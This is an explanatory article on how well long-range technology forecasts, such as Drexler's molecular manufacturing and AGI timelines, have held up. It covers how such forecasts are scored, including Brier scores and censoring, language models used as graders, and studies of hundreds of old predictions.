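# The track record of long-range technology forecasts and its use in debates about AI timelines

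## What a long-range technology forecast claims

A long-range technology forecast is a statement, made at least ten years in advance, about what a technology will be able to do or when it will exist. The ten-year threshold is a convention. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019) uses it, as does the EA Forum's *Long-range forecasting* entry, which notes that no definition is generally accepted. Novelists, engineers and research institutes have published such forecasts for space travel, general-purpose robots, machines that build things molecule by molecule, and computers that think as well as people do. Many of the forecast dates have passed, and people who disagree about how soon AI will match human abilities now use the outcomes as evidence.

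One of these forecasts concerns molecular manufacturing, a proposed way of building large products by mechanically positioning molecules so that every atom is in its designed place. The charitable funder Open Philanthropy interviewed five specialists about it for a review that also appeared as GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015). Two of them were Eric Drexler, whose 1986 book *Engines of Creation* launched the idea, and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. They thought that a version powerful enough to change society might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to go about it, but more than eleven years later nobody has built one.

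Whether Drexler and Phoenix were wrong depends on what one takes them to have claimed.

### Four claims in one forecast

A long-range technology forecast can include several claims: that the technology is possible, that it will exist by some date, that it will exist by some date if something else happens first, and that it will have certain effects once it exists. People tend not to distinguish these claims, although different evidence is relevant to each.

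Whether a technology is possible is a question of physics and chemistry, separate from when it will be built. *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress*, a Foresight Institute chapter on routes to molecular manufacturing, treats "Will it ever be achieved?" and "When will it be achieved?" as separate questions. It gives the example of Charles Babbage's nineteenth-century design for a mechanical computer, which was workable in theory but needed parts more precise than any workshop of his time could make. According to the chapter, no one knows when molecular manufacturing will be achieved, because the timetable depends on what people choose to fund and which tools they build.

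A forecaster can be right about what is possible and wrong about the date. In 1949 the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke expected robot explorers "dotted all over Mars" by about 1983. Karnofsky lists this among Clarke's misses in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. The date was wrong, since no vehicle drove across the Martian surface until 1997, but Clarke was right that robots could explore Mars, and several have.

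The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize, gave separate answers on whether, how and when nanotechnology would arrive. Speaking to Pescovitz in *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*, he said that it would happen, doubted that a universal assembler would be the way to it, and saw "no sensible way of telling" when the field would take off. (An assembler is the molecular-scale machine that would do the positioning in molecular manufacturing; a universal one could build almost anything.) According to *Drexler Smalley Debate*, he later came to hold that assemblers as Drexler envisioned them are physically impossible. If he was right, no forecast date for such a machine could have been correct, but the missed dates are also about what one would expect if the machine is possible and very hard to build.

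A forecast's conditions are easy to overlook because forecasters often put them in the same sentence as the prediction. In 1960 Clarke imagined that, perhaps before the end of the century, huge factories would use cheap power from thermonuclear reactors to extract metals from seawater. The factories never came, so the dated claim failed. But cheap fusion power never came either, so nobody knows whether it would have led to sea-mining.

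Drexler and Phoenix explicitly made their ten-year forecast conditional on money and agreement. On a natural reading, the ten years begin once both are in place. In 2015, Open Philanthropy found no focused research effort aimed at molecular manufacturing. If none has started since, the conditional claim remains untested, and it misled only people who dropped the condition.

Treating a forecast as conditional is open to abuse, since a forecaster or an admirer can excuse any missed date by finding an unmet condition afterwards. The retrospective essay *Drexler’s Nanotech Forecast* says that *Engines of Creation* predicted assemblers within thirty years, then argues that Drexler was assuming a government still able to run something like the Manhattan Project. That may be a fair reading of the book, but a reader proposed this condition after the deadline, so it deserves less credit than one the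 forecaster stated plainly beforehand.

The condition can also be another technology, and in current debates it is often AI. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee discuss a route by which AI systems far more capable than people direct laboratory research and develop tiny self-replicating machines. (Cotra works at METR, which measures what AI systems can do; Lee is a journalist who covers AI and robotics.) Any forecast of the machines by this route must include the uncertainty about when such AI will arrive. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to such AI within fifteen years, and a 40% chance that the machines follow within five years of it. The chance of getting the machines by this route within twenty years is then at least 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. It would be exactly 20% if the AI could arrive only at the fifteen-year mark, and someone who quoted only the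 40% would then be doubling the forecast.

A forecast can be right that a technology will exist and wrong about its effects. A commenter on the forum post *Futurism's Track Record* gives the airship as an example. People wrote about it from the late seventeenth century, a prototype flew in the mid-nineteenth, and factories were producing airships shortly before the First World War. Some writers also expected airships to capture cities and sink navies, but weak frames and wind drag made them poor weapons. The commenter gives no references, so the case is only an illustration. Lee gives a smaller example from his own work. Six years before the conversation with Cotra, he watched delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The robots worked, and the company that makes them has grown a good deal, but they are not everywhere. Lee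 attributes this to some mix of repair costs, human upkeep and thin margins.

The post reports an impression that past futurists were far better at predicting what would be feasible than when, and showed little ability to foresee social consequences or which products would sell. This impression is based on wide reading, not a count of forecasts.

### What would count as arrival

These claims mean little until the technology is defined. In the broad official sense, "nanotechnology" covers carbon nanotubes and scanning microscopes, all of which exist, so a generous judge could declare the forecasts of the 1980s fulfilled. Molecular manufacturing, a narrower sense of the word, is much harder to achieve. Open Philanthropy lists the capabilities that Drexler proposed in his technical book *Nanosystems*, including the assembly of a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (less than three hours)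 and production systems that double their own capital stock in the same time. In 1990, IBM researchers used a microscope tip to spell the company's name with 35 xenon atoms. They positioned the atoms precisely, but this was far from manufacturing, since the pattern held only near absolute zero and no stable chemical bonds kept it together.

Drexler has also narrowed what he means by molecular manufacturing, which he now calls atomically precise manufacturing. He told Open Philanthropy that it does not include a universal assembler that could make any possible object. Anyone judging a forecast therefore has to know whether it was about assemblers or about the factory-like systems of his later work.

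Advanced AI, more commonly called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work humans do. Definitions vary, so even well-informed people can disagree about whether the forecast event has occurred. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while Wikipedia defines it as AI that matches human ability across virtually all cognitive tasks. In January 2026 Cotra disagreed with the writer Dean Ball, who held that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 already met OpenAI's definition or came close. She argued that the model could not yet do useful things that people do, such as run a vending machine at a profit.

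Looser definitions produce earlier dates. Cotra told the 80,000 Hours podcast about a panel in New York where the moderator asked who thought AGI was more likely than not by 2030, defining it as AIs "that can do everything humans can do". Seven or eight people raised their hands. Cotra did not, and she thinks the concept has become more watered down as it has become more mainstream. Vague targets are also an old problem. Muehlhauser quotes a 1964 forecast that automation would reach "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and asks whether a machine that could only pass IQ tests would count.

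A machine that can do all human intellectual work may still need people to keep its power on. Dependency-reducing technologies, such as general-purpose robots, automated chip production and molecular manufacturing, would let AI systems keep running and multiply with less human labour. Foresight Institute's *Foresight with Peripheral Vision* describes the strongest case, in which robots replace the workers in factories that make humanoid worker robots, so human labour no longer limits production.

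The most demanding milestone is self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems and physical infrastructure that could maintain and copy themselves if all humans were gone. Cotra proposed it as a forecasting target because she thought its definition would be harder to weaken than AGI's. Machines would have to repair power plants, mine quartz, make silicon wafers from it, etch the wafers into chips and construct the buildings that house them. The milestone depends on deployment as well as ability. If AI could do all these jobs but people still did some of them and had never built the necessary robots, the systems might fail soon after the people were gone. Forecasts of advanced AI and self-sufficient AI are therefore separate claims, since the first could arrive on time while the second came decades late or not at all.

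### A date, a median and a distribution

The simplest forecast gives a single year, but it is also the hardest to interpret. "Assemblers by 2016" could mean that 2016 is the most likely year, the earliest plausible year, or a deadline the forecaster would bet heavily on. Muehlhauser found that long-range forecasters rarely say how confident they are in numbers, which, he points out, makes their records hard to judge. If half of someone's predictions come true, that is a good record if they were 50% sure of each prediction but a bad one if they were 90% sure.

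Some forecasters give a range. In 2003 Phoenix wrote that there was "very little doubt" that molecular manufacturing would arrive within three decades, and that it might take as little as ten years, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003). The earlier date passed in 2013, but this counts little against his forecast because he had called it only a possibility. His confident prediction extends to 2033.

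A median date is the date by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance that the event has happened. When Cotra wrote in January 2026 that self-sufficient AI was more likely than not within ten years, she placed her median no later than early 2036. A full probability distribution gives the chance that the event happens by each date and the chance that it never happens. Lee came fairly close to giving one for the same event, with a chance of less than 10% within twenty years, a median of fifty years, and a 10 or 20% chance of never. These figures leave a chance of more than 40% that it happens between twenty and fifty years out, and 30 or 40% that it happens later.

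| When self-sufficient AI arrives | Probability implied by Lee's figures |
|---|---|
| Within 20 years | under 10% |
| Between 20 and 50 years | over 40% |
| After more than 50 years | 30–40% |
| Never | 10–20% |

If a forecaster assigns any probability to "never", the average arrival date has no finite value. The median is still finite as long as that probability is less than half, which is one reason forecasters prefer the median.

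A forecaster who gives a median date expects it to pass without the event half the time. Suppose Lee's fifty years pass without self-sufficient AI, and nobody learns anything else relevant. The remaining outcomes made up half of his original probability, so the probability of each doubles, and "never" rises from 10–20% to 20–40%. He should be more doubtful that self-sufficient AI will ever arrive, but still think it more likely than not. Similarly, a missed date for an assembler is evidence for Smalley's view that the machine is impossible, though not very strong evidence.

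Many missed medians are stronger evidence of poor forecasting than one, if they are for unrelated things. A forecaster who gives sound and independent medians for ten technologies should expect about five to arrive late, and has about a one in a thousand chance of seeing all ten arrive late. This calculation doesn't apply when several specialists forecast the arrival of the same machine, because one event settles all their forecasts. If five specialists give dates for an assembler and all five are missed, that is much closer to one failure than five.

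The whole distribution also shows how strongly an outcome would favour one forecast over another. Cotra gives self-sufficient AI more than a 50% chance by early 2036, and Lee's figures put it below 10%. If it has arrived by then, the outcome favours her view over his by more than five to one. If it has not, the outcome favours his, but perhaps by only about 1.8 to one (his 90% or more against her 50% or less).

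### Why old forecasts enter arguments about AI

Nobody can yet check a forecast that advanced AI will arrive in 2035 or 2060, so people who want to know how far to trust one look at older forecasts whose dates have passed. In 2022 Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wrote about this record in response to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had asked how good past thinkers were at predicting the future and told readers not to pick only those famous for having got big things right. The underlying doubt is that if thoughtful people have usually failed to predict events decades ahead, an argument about AI might deserve little weight even when no one can find a flaw in it.

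Karnofsky looked at the record and thought it good enough to keep taking such arguments seriously. The blogger Dan Luu reviewed similar material and judged the record bad. According to *Dan Luu Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, he counts it as evidence against today's attempts at long-range prediction. Much of the wider argument has relied on anecdotes. Muehlhauser observed that writers who believe in long-range forecasting list a few old predictions that look prescient, while skeptics list a few that failed badly.

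He would have preferred experiments in which people use different methods to forecast many events and then wait for the results. Each experiment would take at least ten years, and if Cotra is right, self-sufficient AI will more likely than not exist by then.

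## How forecasts are scored once their dates arrive

Without such experiments, the evidence must come from forecasts that people made long ago, mostly without expecting anyone to grade them. An evaluator collects a set of forecasts, restates each one so that a judge can call it true or false, finds out what happened, computes a score, and compares it with the score a simpler method would have achieved. In 2019, Muehlhauser looked for evaluations of this kind and concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from them. Errors can enter at every step, and careful scoring cannot make up for a badly chosen set of forecasts.

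### Collecting the forecasts

Nobody has a complete list of the technology forecasts that people made in 1970. People still quote some of them as triumphs or blunders, but they have forgotten the dull majority. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 old forecasts came true, and that people still quote 30 of the successes and 30 of the failures. Anyone who scores only the quoted forecasts will find that half came true, when the correct figure is 30%.

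Evaluators can reduce selection bias by choosing their sources before looking at the outcomes and then scoring every forecast in them. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, did this with *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, a 1999 book in which the inventor Ray Kurzweil described the world of 2009. Using the whole book prevents an evaluator from picking out its best or worst predictions, but the choice of book is still not random, since people evaluate Kurzweil because he is famous.

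Some forecasts remain unscored after their dates arrive. Open Philanthropy's staff attach probabilities to what they expect from their grants, and *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports that they had made 2,850 predictions by March 2022. Of the 1,345 that had come due, staff had not yet scored 487 (36%), mainly because they often wait until a grant comes up for renewal. Prieto warns against treating the unscored predictions as a random sample. He also found that the staff's longer-range predictions were about as accurate as their shorter-range ones, but suggests that they may have avoided long-range questions that looked hopeless. If so, the result does not show that distant events are as easy to predict as near ones.

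### Restating each forecast

Some old forecasts need almost no restating before they can be scored. A 1980 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. An evaluator only has to decide how much error to allow.

Other forecasts are much harder to score. A 1964 forecast predicted a central data storage facility "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. What became the internet grew steadily from the late 1960s, so, as Muehlhauser points out, the decade in which the forecast came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Another 1964 forecast predicted "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988, with no indication of how often a reliable forecast could be wrong. Evaluators who supply the missing definition already know what happened, and their choice of definition largely determines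 the score.

The evaluator also decides how many forecasts a passage contains. Kurzweil's book contains 108 predictions according to the tally reproduced in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, 147 according to Kurzweil's essay *How My Predictions Are Faring*, and 172 according to Armstrong's assessment. How a passage is divided can change the score. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One rater marked the first statement false and the second true. Kurzweil gets half marks if these are two predictions, with the credit coming from his statement that local roads would change little, but he gets none if they are a single prediction.

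Splitting can also hurt a forecaster, because one wrong assumption can make every statement that depends on it fail. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* imagined someone issuing a thousand predictions about computer performance in consecutive minutes. The predictions would almost certainly all come true or all fail, so their hit rate would seem to rest on a large sample but provide about as much information as one prediction.

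Forecasters who cannot find a precise wording can name a judge instead. Open Philanthropy cites a question on the forecasting website Metaculus about whether a disputed "low-energy nuclear reaction" technology would prove effective before 2019. Since people might disagree about what counted as convincing evidence, the question page named two people to settle it, with three physicists to vote if those two disagreed. However, judges take time and money, and the forecaster must then partly predict how the judges will think. This method also can't be applied now to a forecast from 1964, because its author can no longer name a judge he would have trusted.

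### Finding out what happened

Even a precise forecast may be impossible to check. In 1967 someone forecast that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. According to Muehlhauser, a study commissioned by Open Philanthropy found two sources for the actual number, but they disagreed substantially and one counted from age 15. For a 1980 forecast that 400 cities would have more than a million inhabitants by 2000, the sources had figures for other years but not for 2000. Statistical agencies have more time to change what they measure before a longer forecast comes due.

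Other outcomes are matters of judgement, and the raters disagree. Armstrong recruited volunteers online, and nine took part. Each worked through the 172 statements in a different random order, grading them on a five-point scale from "true" to "false", with "cannot decide" in the middle. Of their grades, 42% were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. For a separate group on the volunteering site Youtopia, the figures were 30% and 57%. Kurzweil's own assessment counted 102 of 108 predictions right (94%) in one version and 127 of 147 (86%) in another. Leaving out the undecided grades raises the two volunteer groups' shares of true or weakly true grades only to 48% and 34%.

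Self-interest may not fully explain why Kurzweil and the volunteers graded his predictions differently. None of the volunteers was grading their own work, yet the two groups of volunteers ended up twelve points apart. Commenters on the assessment suggested that raters may not know about a product that already exists, while Kurzweil may believe that new products are more widespread than they are. They also noted that readers differ over whether "X is in use" means that X is in use somewhere or nearly everywhere. Even so, the person who wrote a prediction probably should not be the one to grade it. At Open Philanthropy the same person usually does both, which Prieto lists as a possible source of bias.

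### Computing a score

The simplest score is the hit rate:

hit rate = forecasts judged true ÷ forecasts scored

A forecaster's hit rate depends on how the evaluator counts near misses. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, grades its own predictions for the following year. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 predictions. The hit rate is 48% if only full hits count, 57% if partial hits get half credit, and 67% if they get full credit. These are short-range forecasts, but graders of thirty-year forecasts face the same choice, and the predictions they grade are usually worded more vaguely.

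For a forecast that gives a date, the timing error is more informative:

timing error = actual year − forecast year

A positive error means that the technology came later than forecast. The average error can mislead, because if one technology came twenty years late and another came twenty years early, their errors average to zero. An evaluator should therefore also report the average size of the errors, ignoring their sign.

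Timing error is a suitable measure for forecasts of events that happen once. The study that Open Philanthropy commissioned treated every forecast as a claim that something would first occur in about a certain year, which led to counterintuitive judgments in many cases. One of its forecasts was that 52.0% of German women of working age would be registered as employed in 1990. An employment rate can pass 52%, fall back and pass it again, so the year in which it first did so may have little to do with whether the forecast was right. Another was that large corporate farms would not account for a significant number of farms before 2000, which doesn't predict an event that could be assigned a year.

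Neither measure takes account of how sure the forecaster was. If the forecaster stated probabilities, the evaluator can check calibration by putting predictions with similar probabilities into groups and computing for each group:

calibration gap = average stated probability − share that came true

For probabilities above one half, a positive gap means overconfidence. At Open Philanthropy, events to which staff had given more than 90% happened only slightly more than half the time, but that group contained just eight scored predictions. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, note that telling a well-calibrated 70% from a poorly calibrated 60% takes many questions. Under the usual rule of thumb, a gap of two standard errors, it takes more than eighty independent questions. Few historical forecasters left that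 many forecasts at a single level of confidence.

Good calibration alone is also easy to achieve. Someone who gives a 50% chance of heads to every coin toss will have nearly perfect calibration and tell nobody anything. The Brier score also takes account of whether a forecaster can separate the things that will happen from the things that won't:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of predictions, p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Scores range from 0, for a forecaster who is always certain and right, to 1, for one who is always certain and wrong.

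Suppose a forecaster makes ten predictions, gives each a probability of 90%, and sees five come true. Each success adds (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, to the total, and each failure adds (0.9 − 0)², or 0.81, so the average over the ten is 0.41. A second forecaster makes the same ten predictions but gives each 50%. Each prediction then adds 0.25 whether or not it comes true, so the average is 0.25. Both forecasters have a hit rate of 50%, but the first has a far worse score because they claimed to be nearly sure.

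A third forecaster gives five of the ten predictions an 80% chance and the rest a 20% chance. Four of the 80% predictions come true, and so does one of the 20% predictions. Five of the ten again come true, but the Brier score is 0.16.

| Probabilities given | Came true | Penalty for poor calibration | Credit for resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to all ten | 5 of 10 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.41 |
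| 50% to all ten | 5 of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 80% to five, 20% to five | 4 of 5 and 1 of 5 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

When half of the events happen, the score is 0.25 plus the calibration penalty minus the credit for resolution. The penalty is the average squared calibration gap. Resolution is the average squared difference between the share that came true in each group and the share that came true overall, so forecasters get credit when events they gave an 80% chance come true at a different rate from those they gave 20%. Open Philanthropy's staff scored 0.217 with a resolution of only 0.037, which leaves a calibration penalty of about 0.004. Prieto relays an explanation from his colleague Muehlhauser: people can probably become well calibrated just by being aware of the limits of their knowledge, but good resolution takes research, and the staff made most of their predictions in seconds or minutes.

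Forecasters also get their best expected Brier score by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but states p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Muehlhauser found that some studies designed to check forecasts did not use a proper scoring rule, and that many long-range forecasting exercises seem to have had no concrete plan to check their forecasts. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with even the best-known exercises ever went back to grade the forecasts. An expert filling in a questionnaire in 1967 had little to lose by being wrong about 2000, so the old forecasts may understate what the same people could have foreseen if they had tried hard.

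Nobody can compute a Brier score for most old forecasts, because the forecasters used words like "likely" or "possibly", which readers take to mean very different probabilities. Some researchers have proposed inferring the probability from the wording, but Muehlhauser wants the method validated more extensively before he relies on it.

### "Wrong" or "not yet"

Suppose that in 1996 ten people each forecast the year some technology will arrive, with dates spaced five years apart from 2000 to 2045. In 2026 the technology still does not exist. Six of the dates have passed, so those six forecasts were too early, and nobody can score the other four yet. Because every forecast scored so far missed in the same direction, it is natural to conclude that forecasters are always too optimistic.

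But an evaluator in 2026 could only have found forecasts that were too early, because no forecast can be shown to be too late until the technology arrives. The forecasts that may prove too late are for dates still in the future, so the evaluator has to leave them out. Statisticians call this gap in the data censoring.

If the technology then arrives in 2032, seven of the ten dates will have been too early, by 2 to 32 years, and three too late, by 3, 8 and 13 years. The ten dates are 9.5 years too early on average, while the six that an evaluator could mark wrong in 2026 are 19.5 years too early on average. The group was too optimistic in this example, but judging it by those six forecasts alone would make its average error look about twice as large.

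A fairer test is to score all ten forecasts on the same question, such as whether the technology would exist by the end of 2026. Six of the dates imply that it would and four imply that it wouldn't, so four people were right. For the end of 2010, seven of the ten were right. This test is still rough, because someone who gave 2025 as a median date never claimed to be sure that the technology would exist by the end of 2026. If the forecasters had given full probability distributions, an evaluator could compute a Brier score for any year without waiting for the technology to arrive.

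A forecaster can also word a prediction so that it is scored as correct if a technology has not arrived by a given date. In January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published predictions that take the form "by" a certain year, "no earlier than" a certain year, or "not in my lifetime", which he defined as not before 2050. In his yearly scorecards, he colours a prediction only once he can determine whether he was right (Brooks, 2023). "No earlier than 2019" was correct as soon as 2018 ended without the event. A skeptic's predictions can therefore be confirmed one by one as the years pass, while a prediction that something will happen by 2030 stays open until it happens or 2030 ends.

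Evaluators also have to decide how late a technology may be before the forecast counts as wrong. In an interview with Fortune (2017), Kurzweil said that 86% of his 147 predictions for 2009 were correct and 78% were correct to the exact year. The difference is twelve predictions that the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, in a passage that Luu quotes, called "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. A two-year allowance is defensible for a forecast made ten years ahead, but there has to be some limit. Technologies rarely disappear once invented, so if lateness never counts against a forecast, a forecaster's hit rate can hardly fall and will tend to rise with every decade. Evaluators should set the allowance before looking at the results and apply it equally to technologies that came early.

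The opposite distortion appears when someone starts from today's technologies and searches for old forecasts of them. This search misses forecasts of machines that nobody built, so every forecast it finds is of something that eventually arrived.

### Comparing the score with a baseline

To judge a forecaster's hit rate, an evaluator needs to know how an easier method would have done on the same questions. A hit rate of 50% would be terrible for predictions that the population will keep growing, but astonishing for predictions of lottery numbers. Muehlhauser suggests comparing experts' forecasts with a poll of broadly educated people taken at the same time, or with a straight-line extension of the existing trend. An evaluator can't take the poll afterward, but can still extend the trend from data collected before the forecast. That requires something people were already measuring, such as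 population, rather than "sophisticated, high-IQ machines".

Guessing at random is another possible baseline. The psychologist Philip Tetlock gave the forecasters in his studies of political judgement a fixed set of answers to each question, so he knew that random guesses would be right half the time with two answers and a third of the time with three. Old technology forecasts don't come with a list of alternatives. Armstrong wrote that even 30% accuracy was much better than chance for predictions like Kurzweil's, but when a reader asked how to calculate chance here, he replied that this was a subjective impression. The impression may well be right, since a random statement about the future is almost always false. But that also makes chance a very easy baseline to beat, so a comparison with a well-informed person in 1999 would be more useful.

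Brier scores also have to be judged against the base rate. People often use 0.25 as the baseline because a forecaster who always says 50% gets that score. This was sensible at Open Philanthropy, where about half of the predictions came true. But if only one prediction in ten comes true, someone who says 10% every time scores 0.09, so a forecaster who scores 0.20 has done worse than someone who knew only the base rate.

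Even a clear difference in accuracy between two groups of forecasters may not show which methods work. If engineers' forecasts are more accurate than novelists', the engineers may have reasoned better, or they may have picked easier subjects and nearer dates. Randomly assigning people to different methods and giving everyone the same questions would separate these explanations, but Muehlhauser found very few studies whose design allows conclusions about which methods work.

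He also questioned how well the best evidence applies to long-range technology forecasts. Tetlock's Good Judgment Project was rigorous, but most of its forecasts looked one to six months ahead. Tetlock's earlier Expert Political Judgment project included questions about the next ten and twenty-five years, but when Tetlock published the results as a book in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the twenty-five-year ones had come due. The book's "long-term" results therefore mostly cover three to five years. The questions also concerned recurring events with a known history, such as which party would hold a majority. The first assembler and the first self-sufficient AI would be one-time events without such a history, so it is hard to say whether forecasters should expect to do better or worse on them than Tetlock's experts did on elections.

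### Using language models as graders

Grading old predictions by hand is slow. Arb Research, a consultancy, spent about eight person-weeks having people score the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Language models are much cheaper. In *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight*, Karpathy (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to grade how well commenters' remarks had held up in 930 threads from December 2015 on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. This took about an hour and cost $58. He spent a few hours reading the results and found them interesting, but he describes no systematic comparison with human grades.

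Spicer did make such a comparison in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, using a newspaper article by Asimov. Arb's readers had found 14 predictions in the article, and OpenAI's o1 model found 15. Spicer could match ten of Arb's 14 with predictions on the model's list. On seven of those ten, the model gave the same score as Arb, out of three possible scores. Because the sample is so small, this result is compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Spicer had also adjusted his instructions to the model a few times to bring its scores closer to Arb's, so the result probably overstates how well the method would do on an article he had not used for tuning.

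A second comparison had worse results. *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario written in 2021 by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, describes each year from 2022 to 2026. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) reports one person's grades for the first three years, with 19 of 35 predictions totally correct, and compares the grades for 2022 and 2023 with those of OpenAI's o3-mini. On a scale from 0 to 2, the model's scores differed from the human's by 0.75 on average. The human had marked 12 of the 19 predictions for those two years correct, five ambiguous and two incorrect, so marking all 19 correct would have given an average difference of only about 0.47. The model also misdated one prediction to 2030 and graded it as though 2030 had already happened. It had no access to web search, which the human used for some predictions, so newer systems that can search might do much better.

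Some projects check one model's grading against another's. Schnurr (2025) graded predictions from a podcast with GPT-5.1 and xAI's Grok-4.1, which agreed on 89% of the right-or-wrong verdicts. Grok was the harsher grader when they differed. Such agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both models may misread a vague prediction in the same way, and because agreement can be high by chance. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) reports 95% agreement between judge models on one set of forecasts, but most of the items were plainly non-matches. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction for chance, was 0.54, which implies that the judges would have agreed on about 89% of items by chance. Switching judges also lowered one forecasting method's hit rate from 0.55 to 0.30. Part of that drop may come from a technical fault, since the replacement judge returned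 no usable verdicts in 72 of that method's 624 cases.

The most encouraging check used recent questions. Bosse and colleagues built a system that wrote 1,499 forecasting questions in the autumn of 2025 and resolved them in January 2026, using several models with web access. A human expert checked 100 of the questions, chosen at random, and found four errors. But the system had discarded any question that did not seem certain to be resolvable, and the events were only weeks old. Old technology forecasts are often vague, and the evidence may be decades old or lost. In two of the four errors, the system answered yes or no to a question that the expert thought should be void, and this kind of error would matter more for old forecasts. The three Gemini agents that did most of the resolving would not have voided any questions on their own. Kurzweil's human raters, by contrast, put slightly more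 than 10% of his predictions under "cannot decide".

A language model that grades old predictions has also been trained on text about how things turned out. This information is necessary for judging whether a prediction came true, but it interferes with judging how bold the prediction was at the time. *Predicting consumer-technology ownership without a diffusion history* (2026) describes a similar risk. In that study, language models rated 65 consumer technologies on six attributes, and on every attribute their ratings tracked actual ownership in 2022 more closely than human raters' did. The models may simply be better raters, but they already had access to the public record of which products had become common, and the paper acknowledges that this could have influenced their ratings.

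## What studies of hundreds of old forecasts found

Human judges graded the forecasts in the main studies of long-range forecasting. Overall hit rates for forecasts more than ten years ahead range from 14% to 72%. The spread probably depends on which forecasts the researchers chose and what they counted as a hit at least as much as on the forecasters' skill.

### A hundred predictions for the year 2000

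In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his co-author Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists one hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright recruited eight experts with industrial and academic backgrounds to judge the list.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, describes how each expert independently marked every forecast from 1 to 5: 1 for a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 for a good one that had come true, 3 for something that might still happen, 4 for a plain mistake, and 5 if the expert wondered what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average mark was 2 or lower, and about 45% qualified.

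Under this rule, one expert's doubt could make a forecast fail. If seven experts gave a forecast a 2 and one gave it a 3, the average was 2.125 and the forecast failed. To pass despite a 3, it needed a 1 from at least one other expert. The experts differed greatly in how many innovations they thought had occurred, and another eight might have produced a noticeably different total. They agreed most about plainly worded forecasts, such as direct satellite broadcasts to home receivers, and least about ones like new techniques for keeping physically fit.

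The best-rated forecasts included pervasive business use of computers and cheap worldwide communication. Among the worst were human hibernation for months or years and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Albright sorted the list into nine fields and found that about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about half in every other field. He attributes this to trends already visible in 1967, when the underlying technologies were steadily becoming cheaper and more capable. With a hundred forecasts in nine fields, each field averages only about eleven, so one or two verdicts could change a field's rate by ten or twenty points. The gap between computing and the other fields is probably too wide to be explained by these small samples.

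Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better than 45%. They thought they would endorse 90 to 95% of the list, which Muehlhauser takes to mean that they expected that share of the innovations to arrive by 2000. Right after the hundred, they list 25 "less likely" possibilities, which they describe as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That is a range from about 17% to 83%, so they must have put the hundred above 83%. This suggests that Muehlhauser is right, and that they didn't mean only that most of the innovations had a good chance. If they had given every item a 90% chance, their Brier score would have been about 0.45, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% each time.

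Overconfidence aside, it is harder to say whether 45% was a bad result, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely the same innovations were. The book also disclaims any attempt to predict particular aspects of the future, though Muehlhauser thinks this disclaimer applies to its broad scenarios and not to the list.

### Statistical studies of many documents

Albright's study covers one book. The broadest statistical comparisons come from the Tauri Group, a consultancy later renamed Bryce Space and Technology. In 2011 it analysed 300 technology forecasts for the US Defense Department. In 2012 it extended the work and compiled a dictionary of vague terms so that its analysts would read them consistently. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) gives this history. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues published the findings in a journal article, *An examination of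 factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013).

The firm counts a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 therefore passes if the event came between 1997 and 2003. Kott and Perconti (2018), two researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory, summarize the results in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, giving a success rate of 38 or 39% for forecasts up to ten years ahead and only 14% for longer ones. The longer forecasts did worse despite their wider margins, which are six years either way for a 20-year forecast and eighteen months for a 5-year one.

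Fye and colleagues tested nine attributes of the forecasts, and only time horizon and method had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. Methods based on numerical data did best. Forecasts about computers and robots were also more accurate than others, but the reason was not clear from the data. Asking experts produced the most forecasts of events that eventually happened, so Fye and colleagues conclude that experts are best at predicting whether something will occur and quantitative methods are best at predicting when.

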